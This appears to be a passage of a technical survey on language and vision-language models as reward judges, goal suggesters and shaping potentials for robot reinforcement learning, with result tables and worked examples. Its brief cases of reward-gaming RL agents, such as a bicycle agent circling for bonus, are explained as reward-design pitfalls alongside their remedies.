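A score for the whole episode needs few model calls and is easy for people to check. *RoboReward* compares three learned rewards of this type in simulation. A five-level score and a continuous score both worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, while a learned success-or-failure reward did much worse. Partial credit therefore helps even when it is given only at the end of the episode. The team chose five levels because people apply them more consistently than a continuous scale.

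But a score given only at the end of an episode does not show which actions helped. That matters less when episodes are short and the policy already succeeds occasionally, as it did here. On a long task that the robot never finishes, scores along the way can show it what to do next.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, tested three such rewards. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-VL 8B, each for a different question: how far along the task is, whether it is complete, and which of two frames is closer to the goal. A policy for simulated manipulation tasks then trained with one of these rewards, which the system updated every ten steps. These were the success rates:

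| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Progress | 58.9% |
| Completion | 57.0% |
| Comparison of two frames | 56.6% |
| All three added together | 55.3% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Robometer 4B (another progress judge) | 57.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |

The policy was slightly worse after training with RoboReward than before. RoboReward was trained to score the final state of an episode, but here it had to supply a reward every ten steps, so the result suggests that a judge may work poorly on a task it was not trained for. All the differences are small, and each figure comes from a single training run, so the order of the close results could easily change.

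Progress scores are also faster to produce than comparisons. One score took 0.36 seconds, while one comparison took about 7 seconds because the comparison model wrote out its reasoning first. Training lasted about 768,000 steps. With one query every ten steps, run sequentially, progress scores would take about 8 hours and comparisons more than 6 days.

The progress judge's absolute estimates were inaccurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, fine-tuning reduced its mean error from 0.378 to 0.302. Always answering 0.5 would have given an error of 0.273 if the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven possible answers, as the training frames were. Part of the problem is that the labels measure time, so a pause counts as progress. The judge was better at ordering, with a pairwise accuracy of 80% against the simulator's signals on attempts by the starting policy. A reward can be useful if it usually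 rises when the robot gets closer to the goal, even when its values are wrong.

Wu and colleagues also used the judge to train policies on real robots. They collected 60 attempts per task, scored them afterwards with the judge, and trained the policy to imitate the better ones. Success rose on all four tasks, for example from 47% to 62% on opening a drawer and from 8% to 88% on pulling out a tissue, with 60 trials each. When the original Qwen3-VL scored the attempts instead, success rose to 95% on the tissue but fell to 18% on the drawer. Fine-tuning made the judge more dependable across tasks, though not better on every one.

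### Learning from failures that have no score

Robots produce plenty of real failures, but a score for each moment of a failed attempt is hard to define. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that learns progress scores from successful demonstrations. The judge also compares pairs of whole attempts and learns only which one better fits the instruction, so a failed attempt can be useful without a score. The pairs also include rewound videos and videos of other tasks. All videos have eight frames, so that the judge cannot use length as a clue to quality.

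Robometer was trained this way on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. It was 32% better, in relative terms, than earlier judges at telling successful attempts from poorer ones. Liang and colleagues report policies with 2.4 to 4.5 times the success rate of the best alternative in each of several uses. The advantage over Wu and colleagues' starting policy was less than 2 percentage points, so gains as large as those Liang and colleagues report clearly depend on the setting.

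### Measuring each step from several cameras

A single camera often cannot show whether the robot's fingers have a firm grip, so Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a judge on pictures from several cameras, including one on the robot's wrist. Their reward method, Dopamine-Reward, also replaces progress labels based only on time. People mark the key moments in each demonstration, and every stage between two key moments counts for the same amount of progress, however long it takes.

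The judge sees the start, the goal, and a "before" and "after" state, and predicts how much of the remaining distance the robot has covered. If progress is Φ, the target is:

- forward: (Φ after − Φ before) / (1 − Φ before)
- backward: (Φ after − Φ before) / Φ before

If progress on the cup task rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the robot has covered half of what remained, so the answer is 0.5. If progress falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the robot has lost half of its progress, so the answer is −0.5. Updating the total with these fractions always keeps it between 0 and 1, whereas adding up raw changes could push it outside that range as errors accumulate.

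The system averages three estimates of progress, which start from the previous state, the beginning of the task and the goal. An optional check guards against false rewards in unfamiliar situations. If the estimate from the beginning puts the robot at 90% and the estimate from the goal puts it at 30%, at least one must be wrong, and the system mostly ignores the new reading. The check can catch errors that make these two estimates disagree, but it misses errors that shift both in the same way.

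If the arm received its progress score as reward at every step, it could again get more reward by holding the cup than by shelving it. Tan and colleagues avoid this with potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in the score rather than the score itself.

They trained the judge on 35 million samples from about 3,400 hours of video, and report 92.8% accuracy in assessing progress. After they adapted it to a new task with one demonstration, a real robot's success rate rose from almost zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, which took roughly an hour. The method requires several cameras, a picture of the goal and a demonstration of the task, which take more preparation than a written instruction.

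### When scores and comparisons disagree

A model that both scores and compares videos may give conflicting judgments. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, collected scores and comparisons from GPT-5 mini and found that in about 20% of pairs, the video with the lower score had won the direct comparison. The comparisons agreed better with human judgments, so the team kept them and changed the scores as little as possible to make the two consistent.

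In the worked example, the comparisons rank four items from worst to best, but the scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5, so the middle two are reversed. The method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up, which gives 1, 3, 3 and 5. The method removes every reversal in the training data, but the scores no longer show which of the middle two was better. It improves the scores only if the comparisons are right.

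Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 4B on the corrected scores, the comparisons, and similar labels for answers to questions about the videos. The last column shows how often a judge's own scores and comparisons agreed:

| Judge | Mean error in progress scores (1 to 5) | Correct comparisons of two attempts | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 60.9% | 56.1% |
| TrustRoboReward 4B | 0.96 | 83.2% | 71.9% |
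| GPT-5 mini | 1.00 | 82.4% | 68.1% |

In this later test, on a new set of human-labelled examples, RoboReward 8B was still the best at scoring but did badly at comparisons, which it hadn't been trained to make. Most of TrustRoboReward's advantage at comparisons came from training on them, since a model trained on the uncorrected labels got 82.4% right. Correcting the labels mainly improved self-consistency, from 64.8% to 71.9%.

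There is little evidence that this judge trains better robots. The only test of it as a reward trained a system that predicts videos of robot tasks from a starting image. Annotators preferred this system's videos to those from a system trained with RoboReward 4B in about 69% of 68 comparisons, but no robot carried out the tasks.

### Accepting only a confident yes

A simpler remedy for a lenient judge is to set a stricter standard for success. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot partly on imagined attempts. A video-generating model predicted what would happen when the robot acted, a judge picked out the successes, and the policy learned to imitate them. The judge had to be strict because the policy would also learn to imitate any failure that the judge accepted.

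The video model also lacked examples of failure. After training on expert demonstrations, it showed success in 11 of 20 interactions that had failed in reality. Adding the robot's own attempts, including the failed ones, to the training data reduced this to 1 of 20.

The judge was Qwen3-VL 4B, fine-tuned on real attempts that people had marked as successes or failures. When it answered yes or no on 40 labelled videos, it accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures, so about a third of the accepted videos were failures. A yes-or-no answer treats a probability of 0.55 much like one of 0.95. Guo and colleagues then accepted a video only if the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the number of accepted failures.

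After two rounds, average success on five real tasks, including scooping snacks and erasing a whiteboard, rose from 46% to 87%. Imitating only the successful real attempts gave 75%. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy without the threshold, so how much of the gain came from it is unknown.

A strict threshold suits this method because false positives do more harm than missed successes, and the video model can always generate more attempts. It would be riskier on a real robot that rarely succeeds, because the judge might reject its few successes. The value of 0.8 is also specific to this model and these tasks. Another designer would need to label a few dozen of their robot's attempts and find a threshold that rejects the failures but accepts enough successes.

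## Having the model set goals and spread reward over an episode

A reward that arrives only when the cup is on the shelf is hard to learn from, partly because an untrained arm almost never gets it. When the arm succeeds after 100 steps, the reward doesn't show which of those steps helped. If the arm bumped the cup away at step 30 and then recovered, a simple training algorithm makes every action in the episode more likely, including the bump. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

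Progress judges ease both problems by scoring the video as the robot works. Language models also contain general knowledge about tasks, for example that a hand must grasp a cup before lifting it. Researchers have used this knowledge to suggest goals, estimate how promising each state is, split tasks into stages, and review finished episodes.

### Goals from a language model

An older remedy for rare rewards is to pay the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, object that most unfamiliar states in a large environment are useless. A household robot could go on finding new arrangements of the furniture forever. Their system, ELLM, pays the agent for reaching goals that a language model suggests:

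1. A program describes the current state in words, including what the agent sees and carries.
2. The language model receives this description and a list of possible verbs, and suggests goals such as "chop tree".
3. After the agent acts, another program describes what just happened.
4. A small text encoder compares that description with each goal. If the highest cosine similarity passes a threshold, the agent receives it as reward, and otherwise it receives 0.

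ELLM rewards the agent for each goal only once per episode, which stops it from repeating an easy one. Du and colleagues found this rule essential. Similarly, Motif, the NetHack system of Klissarov and colleagues, failed without its penalty for repeated messages.

The main test was Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. The agents explored without any reward from the game, and Codex suggested the goals. ELLM's agents unlocked about six achievements per episode, while agents rewarded for novelty unlocked fewer than three. An ideal version, which drew only sensible goals from the game's own list and detected perfectly when they were achieved, unlocked nine.

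About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable. Another 5%, such as building a house, were impossible in the game, but they did no harm because the agent could never collect the reward. Missing suggestions did more harm. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, a key skill, so ELLM never rewarded it.

A second test suggests that better goals produce better agents. In Housekeep, a simulator where a robot tidies rooms, the language model had to classify whether each object belonged in each place. It identified 86% and 88% of the correct places in two rooms, but only 50% and 67% in the other two. The agents explored much more successfully in the first two rooms. The test covered only four rooms, so other differences between them could also have contributed to this result.

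### ELLM in the original game

Du and colleagues changed Crafter in ways that probably favoured ELLM. In the original game, a single "do" action means "attack" in front of a zombie and "eat" in front of a plant. They replaced it with many verb-noun pairs, including useless ones such as eating a zombie, which gave the language model more nonsensical actions to rule out. They also made enemies easier to defeat and reduced the materials needed to build a table.

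In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) later compared ELLM with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with their own system, SGRL. They tested all three in Craftax-Classic, a fast reimplementation of the original game. The score combines the success rates of all 22 achievements and gives extra weight to rare ones.

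| Method | Score after 5 million steps | Reward per episode | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no language model | 24.8% ± 5.7 | 11.9 ± 1.1 | 13,530 |
| ELLM | 28.4% ± 2.5 | 12.2 ± 1.0 | 90 |
| SGRL | 33.8% ± 1.5 | 13.0 ± 0.3 | 1,850 |
| Human experts | 50.5% ± 6.8 | 14.3 ± 2.3 | – |

ELLM's large advantage had almost disappeared, and the remaining difference is within the variation between runs. At these speeds, ELLM also needs more than 15 hours for 5 million steps, while PPO needs about 6 minutes, so PPO could have trained for 150 times as many steps in the same time.

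The changes to the game may not fully explain the result. Qi and colleagues compared ELLM with an agent that learned from the game's own reward, whereas Du and colleagues had tested exploration without that reward. Qi and colleagues also asked for new goals only every 200 steps to save time, and they used a different language model, DeepSeek-V3. I still take the result as a warning that ELLM adds little when the game already rewards the achievements and the action list contains few useless options. The ELLM variant in Huang and colleagues' study of noisy similarity rewards did even worse, lowering the score in Crafter.

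Suggested goals have helped in other designs. In *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), a language model gave an agent five goals for each description of its surroundings. In Crafter, the agent beat every method it was compared with, including DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and uses no language. Goals from GPT-4 worked better than goals from GPT-3.5.

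SGRL uses less computation to set goals by having DeepSeek-R1 write a program that chooses them. The program reads the state description and returns three goals with weights, which the language model revises every 2 million steps. The goals become an extra input to the policy. A language model also lists the actions that suit each goal, and SGRL blocks the others. The blocking is strictest 40% of the way through training and stops for the last fifth. After 10 million steps, this schedule gave a score of 43.9%, compared with 40.0% for no blocking and 38.5% for strict blocking throughout.

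### Paying for changes in potential

Paying once per goal stops simple repetition, but it can still change what the agent tries to do. An agent may collect side goals instead of finishing the task. Potential-based shaping gives guidance without this risk. If Φ(s) is the value, or potential, that the designer assigns to state s, each move from s to the next state s′ earns this bonus on top of the task reward:

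bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose there are two states, A with potential 0 and B with potential 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent walks back and forth between them. The table compares this bonus with a plain bonus of 1 for each arrival at B:

| Step | Move | Potential-based bonus | The same, discounted | Plain bonus, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A to B | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
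| 1 | B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | A to B | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| 3 | B to A | −1 | −0.729 | 0 |

Each round trip earns exactly zero under potential-based shaping. With the plain bonus, the agent can collect reward indefinitely, and the discounted total approaches 5.3. If finishing the task gives a reward of 1, the agent gets more by walking in circles. In a well-known case from 1998, which Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards its goal and rode in circles to collect it. This failure motivated the theorem of Ng and colleagues (1999) that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged.

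The reason is the same cancellation, over a whole episode. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. With the discounting included, everything in between cancels:

shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

Here T is the number of steps. The agent doesn't choose its first state, so the last term lowers the return of every policy equally. The other term depends on the final state, which the agent does influence, so it could change which policy is best. If a cup hovering in front of the shelf had a potential of 0.8, the arm would get extra return for ending the episode there. The potential of every final state must therefore be 0.

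Hovering earlier in the episode doesn't increase the reward either. With γ = 0.99, each step at a potential of 0.8 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008, whereas the simple shaping reward in the first cup example gave 0.25 for each step of holding the cup.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes the best policies, but a real training run may never find one. It also doesn't guarantee that shaping will speed up learning. A misleading potential can send the agent in the wrong direction for a long time, and Bahrpeyma notes that theory establishes far less about learning speed than about which policies are best. Shaping also doesn't fix faults in the task reward, such as the one that favoured flipping the brick.

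The original result assumes that the potential stays fixed. Later work extended it to potentials that change during training, which matters when a model's labels keep improving the potential. But Bahrpeyma finds little theory on how a changing bonus interacts with neural networks and stored experience, and most current systems use both.

### Potentials from comparisons of images

The theorem makes shaping attractive for an unreliable judge, because mistakes in the potential should cost time without changing the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested this idea. Their system, VLM-PBRS, collects comparisons of images in the same way as RL-VLM-F and fits a preference model r by Bradley-Terry. It then turns r into a potential:

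Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s)), or 0 if s is a final state

The function σ keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9, below the task's success reward of 1, so reaching the goal always brings a net gain. The system refits the potential during training and recalculates the bonuses for all stored experience. The judges were small open models: Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) for the MetaWorld arm and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) for a simulated kitchen.

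Müller and Kudenko compared two ways of adding such labels to the success reward. VLM-PBRS used the labels as a potential, and RL-VLM-F used them directly as reward. Always choosing the same position would have been right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct labels | As a potential | Directly as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 75% | Faster learning | About as good as shaping |
| Turn on burner | 70% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
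| Use light switch | 60% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
| Press button | 59% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
| Open window | 55% | Faster learning | About as good as shaping |
| Open door | 49% | Slightly better than no shaping | Worse than the success reward alone |
| Open drawer | 48% | Slightly better than no shaping | Worse than the success reward alone |

Shaping never did worse than the success reward alone, while direct use had mixed results even with fairly accurate labels. The comparison puts RL-VLM-F at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues designed it for more capable judges. Still, it supports shaping when the designer can run only a small model and the environment already provides a trustworthy success reward.

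Part of the gain may not depend on the judge's knowledge. On the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the judge with a simulated one whose accuracy they could set, and did 20 training runs at each level. Learning clearly improved at accuracies of 60% and above. Judges that were usually wrong slowed the agents down at first, but even when every label was wrong, the agents eventually learned the task and overtook agents trained without shaping. They suggest that any changing bonus, even a misleading one, may make the arm explore more. The slight gains on the door and drawer tasks are therefore poor evidence that the judge understood the pictures.

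Ovis2 also chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, regardless of which image came second. Showing the model a few pairs in both orders before training can reveal this bias.

### Earlier potentials from text

Before these image-based potentials, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, built potentials from a language model's general knowledge of an environment. An agent first explored without a task, and a program described its behaviour in words. GPT-4 then supplied the potential in one of three ways:

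- **Code.** It wrote a program that assigns a value to each state, and revised it over 20 rounds.
- **Preferences.** It compared pairs of five-step recordings, and a small network learned the potential from its choices.
- **Goals.** It listed goals that an agent might pursue in situations like the recorded ones. The potential was the similarity between the agent's recent behaviour and the closest relevant goal.

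The goal version uses much the same suggestions as ELLM, but turns them into a potential, so walking towards a goal and then away from it earns no net reward. Because GPT-4 was never given a task, one potential could serve many tasks. In large Minigrid mazes, all three versions generally learned faster than methods that reward novelty, even when the target was a key or a purple object, neither of which had been a target in the first exploration. On tasks with two targets in sequence, the novelty methods hardly ever succeeded.

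Code depended more on the model's ability than preferences or goals did. The code was worse with GPT-3.5, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 could not write a working program. Llama 2's preferences and goals were only slightly worse than those from the GPT models. Zhang and colleagues did not use code in Crafter because the agent there sees images.

A language model can also estimate values for actions instead of states. In Wu's *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics* (2024), GPT-4 writes a program that lists example state-action pairs with the total future reward to expect from each. The agent's value network learns these estimates first, and ordinary training then corrects them. A wrong estimate wastes some exploration but doesn't change the task reward. This approach is closely related to shaping. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*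 notes Wiewiora's 2003 result that potential-based shaping is equivalent to a particular choice of starting values. Wu found that GPT-4's estimates got worse in more complex environments, where the agent most needs help.

### Stages and reward machines

A potential that depends only on the current state cannot express every task. Suppose the arm has to ring a bell and then put the cup on the shelf. After the bell stops ringing, nothing in the scene shows whether the arm has rung it. A reward machine solves this by keeping track of the stage the task has reached. It is a finite automaton, meaning a short list of stages and the events that lead from one to another:

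| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bell not yet rung | The arm rings the bell | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2. Bell rung, hand empty | The hand grasps the cup | 3 | 0.25 |
| 3. Holding the cup | The cup slips from the hand | 2 | 0 |
| 3. Holding the cup | The cup is on the shelf and the hand has let go | Finished | 1 |

The policy receives the stage along with the state, so it can learn different behaviour for each stage. The stages also help with credit assignment, because the arm gets a reward soon after ringing the bell instead of only at the end of the episode.

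With this machine, the arm can grasp the cup, drop it and grasp it again, collecting 0.25 each time. A designer can prevent this by giving each stage a potential and rewarding only the discounted changes in potential, with a separate reward for success. Bahrpeyma treats such potentials as fixed functions of the state and stage together, so the ordinary shaping theorem applies.

In ARM-FM and similar systems, a foundation model writes the reward machine. People can check a list of stages more easily than a long reward program because they can quickly see whether a stage is missing or out of order. The grounding problem remains, because some program still has to detect each event.

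The damage from a wrong list depends on how training uses it. Suppose the model adds a stage in which the arm opens a cupboard door, but the shelf has no door. If the machine is the only source of reward, it never gets past that stage, and the arm gets no reward for putting the cup on the shelf. If the model omits the requirement to let go, the machine gives reward while the hand still holds the cup. When the stages only supply potentials on top of a correct success reward, the same mistakes can slow learning but cannot make the wrong behaviour optimal. A designer who can measure success should therefore keep the success reward separate from the model's plan.

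### Crediting steps after the episode

All these methods decide what to reward before the agent acts. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method, RICL, that waits until the episode is over. The agent is itself a language model that reads the state as text and chooses an action. RICL then goes through these steps for each state the agent visited:

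1. A second language model reads what happened from that state onwards, including the rewards, and writes advice for that one decision.
2. RICL adds the advice to the agent's prompt and calculates the probability of each action again.
3. It compares the new probabilities with the old ones.

If the advice raises an action's probability, the action was probably a good choice. Each action's value is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the advice to its probability without it. If the advice raises "move left" from 20% to 60% and lowers "move right" from 80% to 40%, their values are log 3 = 1.10 and log 0.5 = −0.69. After scaling and a correction that is the same for every action in the state, these values estimate the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average choice there.

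The paper proves that any such change in probabilities can be explained by some reward function. This would hold even if the advice were nonsense, so only experiments can show whether the estimate matches the real task.

The first experiment used a row of cells with a key at the left end and a door at the right. The agent has to walk away from the door to get the key before it can open the door, which makes it hard to assign credit to the early steps. RICL estimated the advantages accurately from about 10 recorded runs, while the usual method of averaging returns needed about 1,000. The puzzle is tiny and its logic is familiar, so it is unusually easy for a language model to explain.

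RICOL, the full training method, uses these estimates to update the agent. The agent was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini wrote the advice. On four tasks from BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions, PPO training of a similar-sized language model needed about 10 times as many steps as RICOL, and small networks trained from scratch needed about 50 times as many. The trained agent also did better than GPT-4o mini, which succeeded at most 40% of the time when it chose the actions itself.

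The savings are measured only in environment steps. RICOL also needs written advice for each state in every recorded run, so it makes most sense where steps are hard to collect and model calls are easy to run. Training used the model's estimates first, then switched to the environment's real rewards, so the final success rates reflect both phases.

Training worked despite some wrong advice. In one test, the agent received simple hand-written feedback to keep or change each action, and a set share of that feedback was wrong. The agent still learned when only 70% was right, compared with 50% for random feedback. This is probably because each update keeps the agent close to its previous policy, which limits the effect of any one mistake. These errors were random, however, and systematic errors are more dangerous.

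RICL also has to calculate a probability for every possible action. That works when there are only a few possible moves on a grid, but our robot arm's motors can turn by any amount, so the method would need changes before it could be used to identify which of the arm's 100 steps put the cup on the shelf.

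## Combining the model with demonstrations, corrections and questions to people

A language model's general knowledge of a task does not include a particular user's preferences, such as whether they would rather wait ten seconds or wipe up a spill. The user has to supply these through demonstrations, corrections or answers to questions. All of these take effort, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from a few of them.

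### Features from a model, weights from a demonstration

Because many reward functions fit the same demonstration, inverse reinforcement learning needs somebody to narrow down what the reward can depend on. Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, gave that job to a vision-language model:

1. GPT-4o receives the simulator's code, a task description and pictures of a demonstration. It writes a program that computes features, such as the cup's height or tilt.
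2. The reward is a weighted sum of the features. The system trains a policy on the current weights and compares each feature's total in the policy's episodes with its total in the demonstrations. It then raises the weights of features that the demonstrations have more of and lowers the others.
3. GPT-4o receives both sets of totals and revises the features.

Suppose GPT-4o names two features for carrying a full cup, speed and levelness. The arm can take only two routes, and a person demonstrates the careful one.

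| Route | Speed | Levelness |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (demonstrated) | 4 | 10 |
| Fast | 9 | 6 |

With weights of 0.5 each, the fast route earns 7.5 and the careful route 7, so the policy takes the fast route. The demonstration's total is 5 lower than the policy's for speed and 4 higher for levelness. ELEMENTAL divides these differences by the sum of their sizes, 9, which gives −0.56 and 0.44. With a step size of 0.2, the weights move to 0.39 and 0.59, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.40 for speed and 0.60 for levelness. The careful route now earns 7.6 and the fast one 7.2, so the policy switches to the careful route. Its totals then match the demonstration's, so the weights stop changing.

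Any levelness weight above 5/9 (about 0.56) would explain this demonstration equally well; the search just stopped at 0.60. These weights can lead to different choices when the options change. If a better gripper raised the fast route's levelness to 7, a user with a levelness weight of 0.60 would prefer the fast route (7.8 to 7.6), while a user with a weight of 0.90 would still prefer the careful one (9.4 to 7.2). Another demonstration or a well-chosen question could distinguish these users. But if GPT-4o had left levelness off its list, no weights could represent a dislike of spills.

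Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL on nine simulated robot tasks, with five demonstrations each. No people took part, because policies trained by reinforcement learning supplied the demonstrations. ELEMENTAL beat Eureka on eight of the nine tasks and by 42% on average. These are three of the tasks, with higher scores being better:

| Method | Four-legged robot running | Robot arm opening a cabinet | Robot hand turning an object |
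|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning without GPT-4o's features | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Eureka | 6.88 | 0.21 | 11.12 |
| ELEMENTAL | 8.49 | 0.36 | 22.97 |
| ELEMENTAL, with pictures of random behaviour | 7.13 | 0.00 | 20.75 |

The average counts one task as a 100% improvement because Eureka never produced a working program for it. A more convincing test changed the running task so that a reward GPT-4o might remember from its training data would be less useful. When the robot had to run backwards, ELEMENTAL scored 9.3 and Eureka 5.6. ELEMENTAL's runtime was about two and a half times Eureka's. People give less consistent demonstrations than a trained policy does, and Chen and colleagues list the need for high-quality demonstrations as a limitation.

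### Letting the model's rankings set the numbers

In *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024) fit the numbers in a reward function without demonstrations. GPT-4 writes a reward program in which every number is adjustable. After the policy has trained on it for a while, the system describes the final state of several episodes in text, and both GPT-4 and the reward function rank the episodes. Where the two rankings disagree, the system treats GPT-4's as correct and searches for numbers that reduce the disagreement, using the Bradley-Terry formula. It includes some pairs on which the rankings already agree, so that fixing one mistake does not create another.

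In a drawer-opening task, for example, the policy learned to hold the handle without pulling, because pulling often broke contact and lost the reward for touching it. GPT-4 ranked episodes higher when they had a longer pull, so the system increased the weight on pulling. If the rankings agree but the robot still fails too often, GPT-4 also suggests which numbers to change. The system uses only the direction of each suggestion, since language models are better at judging whether a weight is too low than at choosing its exact value.

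On a chair-pushing task, using both the rankings and the suggested directions raised the success rate from 69% with GPT-4's original numbers to 84%. Using only the rankings gave 74%, and using only the suggested directions gave 76%. These are averages of five runs that varied a lot, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The environment's hand-written reward peaked at 35%.

The method also did far better than Eureka on two of three further tasks, including opening a door, where it succeeded 100% of the time and Eureka 0%. The comparison put Eureka at a disadvantage because its policies trained for only five rounds before each revision. Zeng and colleagues note that visible progress on these tasks often takes hundreds of rounds.

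The method uses no evidence from people. The same model proposes the features and ranks the results, so if it leaves spills out of the features, the descriptions it ranks will not mention them either. A user could rank the results instead, and the system would then learn that user's preferences. Because the descriptions cover only the final state, the method is better suited to placing a cup than to carrying it smoothly.

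### What a choice of words adds

People rarely state their preferences in full, but how they word each request contains clues. If a shelf holds a small plastic cup and a large glass one, "the plastic one" and "the small one" refer to the same cup, but "the plastic one" suggests that the speaker worries about breakages, while "the small one" suggests that they want less to drink.

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, turned this idea into a formula. They assumed that a speaker has two aims, getting the right item now and describing preferences that will matter later:

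P(words | preferences, options) = α P(words | best option) + (1 − α) P(words | preferences)

The number α, set to 0.5, controls the balance between the two aims. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of preferences that would have made someone likely to speak that way.

To test the formula, pairs of paid online workers played 813 flight-booking games. One player received invented preferences about eight features, such as airline and price, and described the best of three flights. The other tried to book it. The model then read the messages from the 91 highest-scoring games and chose from new sets of three flights:

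| How the model used the messages | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| As pointing to a flight, whose features then reveal the preferences | 52.8% |
| As descriptions of preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Guessing would give 33%, and knowing three of the eight preferences exactly would give about 60%. Combining the two readings therefore helped only slightly, and the evaluation used the games in which people had communicated best. The two readings helped at different times. Descriptions were most useful early, because people tend to mention their strongest preferences first, while the flights they picked kept adding information about features that nobody mentioned. The language model was BERT, which is much smaller than current models, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current models could infer.

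### Picking the best and worst video

In other systems, people react to what the agent has learned. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 writes six reward programs, and the system trains a policy on each. A person watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the programs that produced those two videos, with records of how the values of their terms changed during training, and writes six new programs. Unlike Eureka, ICPL never uses a task score.

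Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Over five rounds that makes 45, and choosing the overall winner adds four more, for a total of 49. Three established methods that fit a reward model from scratch did worse on the harder tasks even with 15,000 comparisons, when the task score made the choices in place of a person. But those methods start with no knowledge of the task, whereas GPT-4 reads the environment's code. A better baseline for the value of feedback is GPT-4 writing 30 programs without any. Five volunteers took part in the human version of this test:

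| Task | 30 programs, no feedback | Feedback from a volunteer | Feedback simulated from the task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering drone | −0.041 | −0.018 | −0.020 |
| Four-legged robot running | 9.4 | 11.1 | 12.0 |
| Humanoid running | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Shadow robot hand | 9.5 | 10.7 | 13.2 |
| Allegro robot hand | 23.9 | 24.1 | 25.0 |

Feedback from volunteers raised every score, but the gains on the humanoid and the Allegro hand were much smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the performance came from GPT-4's knowledge rather than from the volunteers. Eureka scored 10.9 on the running task in the ICPL experiments and 6.9 in the ELEMENTAL experiments. One group reported the best score during training and the other reported the average near the end, which is a reason not to compare ELEMENTAL and ICPL directly.

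Human judgement mattered more for making a humanoid jump like a person, a task with no formula for success. Programs written without feedback usually made the robot lift one leg and push off with the other. In the first round, a volunteer rejected a robot that hopped this way and chose one that tried to jump with both legs but failed. Later robots bent both legs and lowered their upper bodies before jumping. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the result to the best jump from programs written without feedback. But all 20 compared the same two videos, so their votes are weak evidence of how often the method would work with a different volunteer giving feedback. The volunteer giving feedback also had to wait several hours in each round while the policies trained.

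### Spoken corrections for several agents

A best-and-worst choice doesn't explain what went wrong, which is a particular problem when several agents share a task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, let people say it in words. Three simulated cooks learn to prepare a salad together, and training pauses up to five times so that a person can watch a video and comment. If the person says that the red chef should fetch the onion, GPT-4o assigns the comment to that chef and picks a matching formula from a fixed list:

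extra reward = −(distance between the red chef and the onion)

This rewards the chef for standing by the onion but not for picking it up, so the original reward for delivering a salad is still needed to encourage the remaining steps. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* notes that Language to Rewards, an earlier system with a similarly restricted set of options, could express less than free-form code but had a more stable connection to the environment.

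Some comments will be wrong, so M3HF keeps a pool of rewards for each cook and adjusts their weights. A new reward starts with a moderate weight, and the weights of older ones gradually shrink. The weight of the reward from the newest comment then rises if the cooks do better on the original reward and falls, sometimes to zero, if they don't.

On one of the harder kitchen layouts, M3HF scored 165 per episode after 400 training iterations. The same learning algorithm without feedback scored 19, and the best of three hand-written helper rewards scored 69. Removing the weight adjustment cut average performance by a third, and taking feedback only at the start cut it by more than half. Each result comes from three runs, and the paper does not state how many people gave the feedback.

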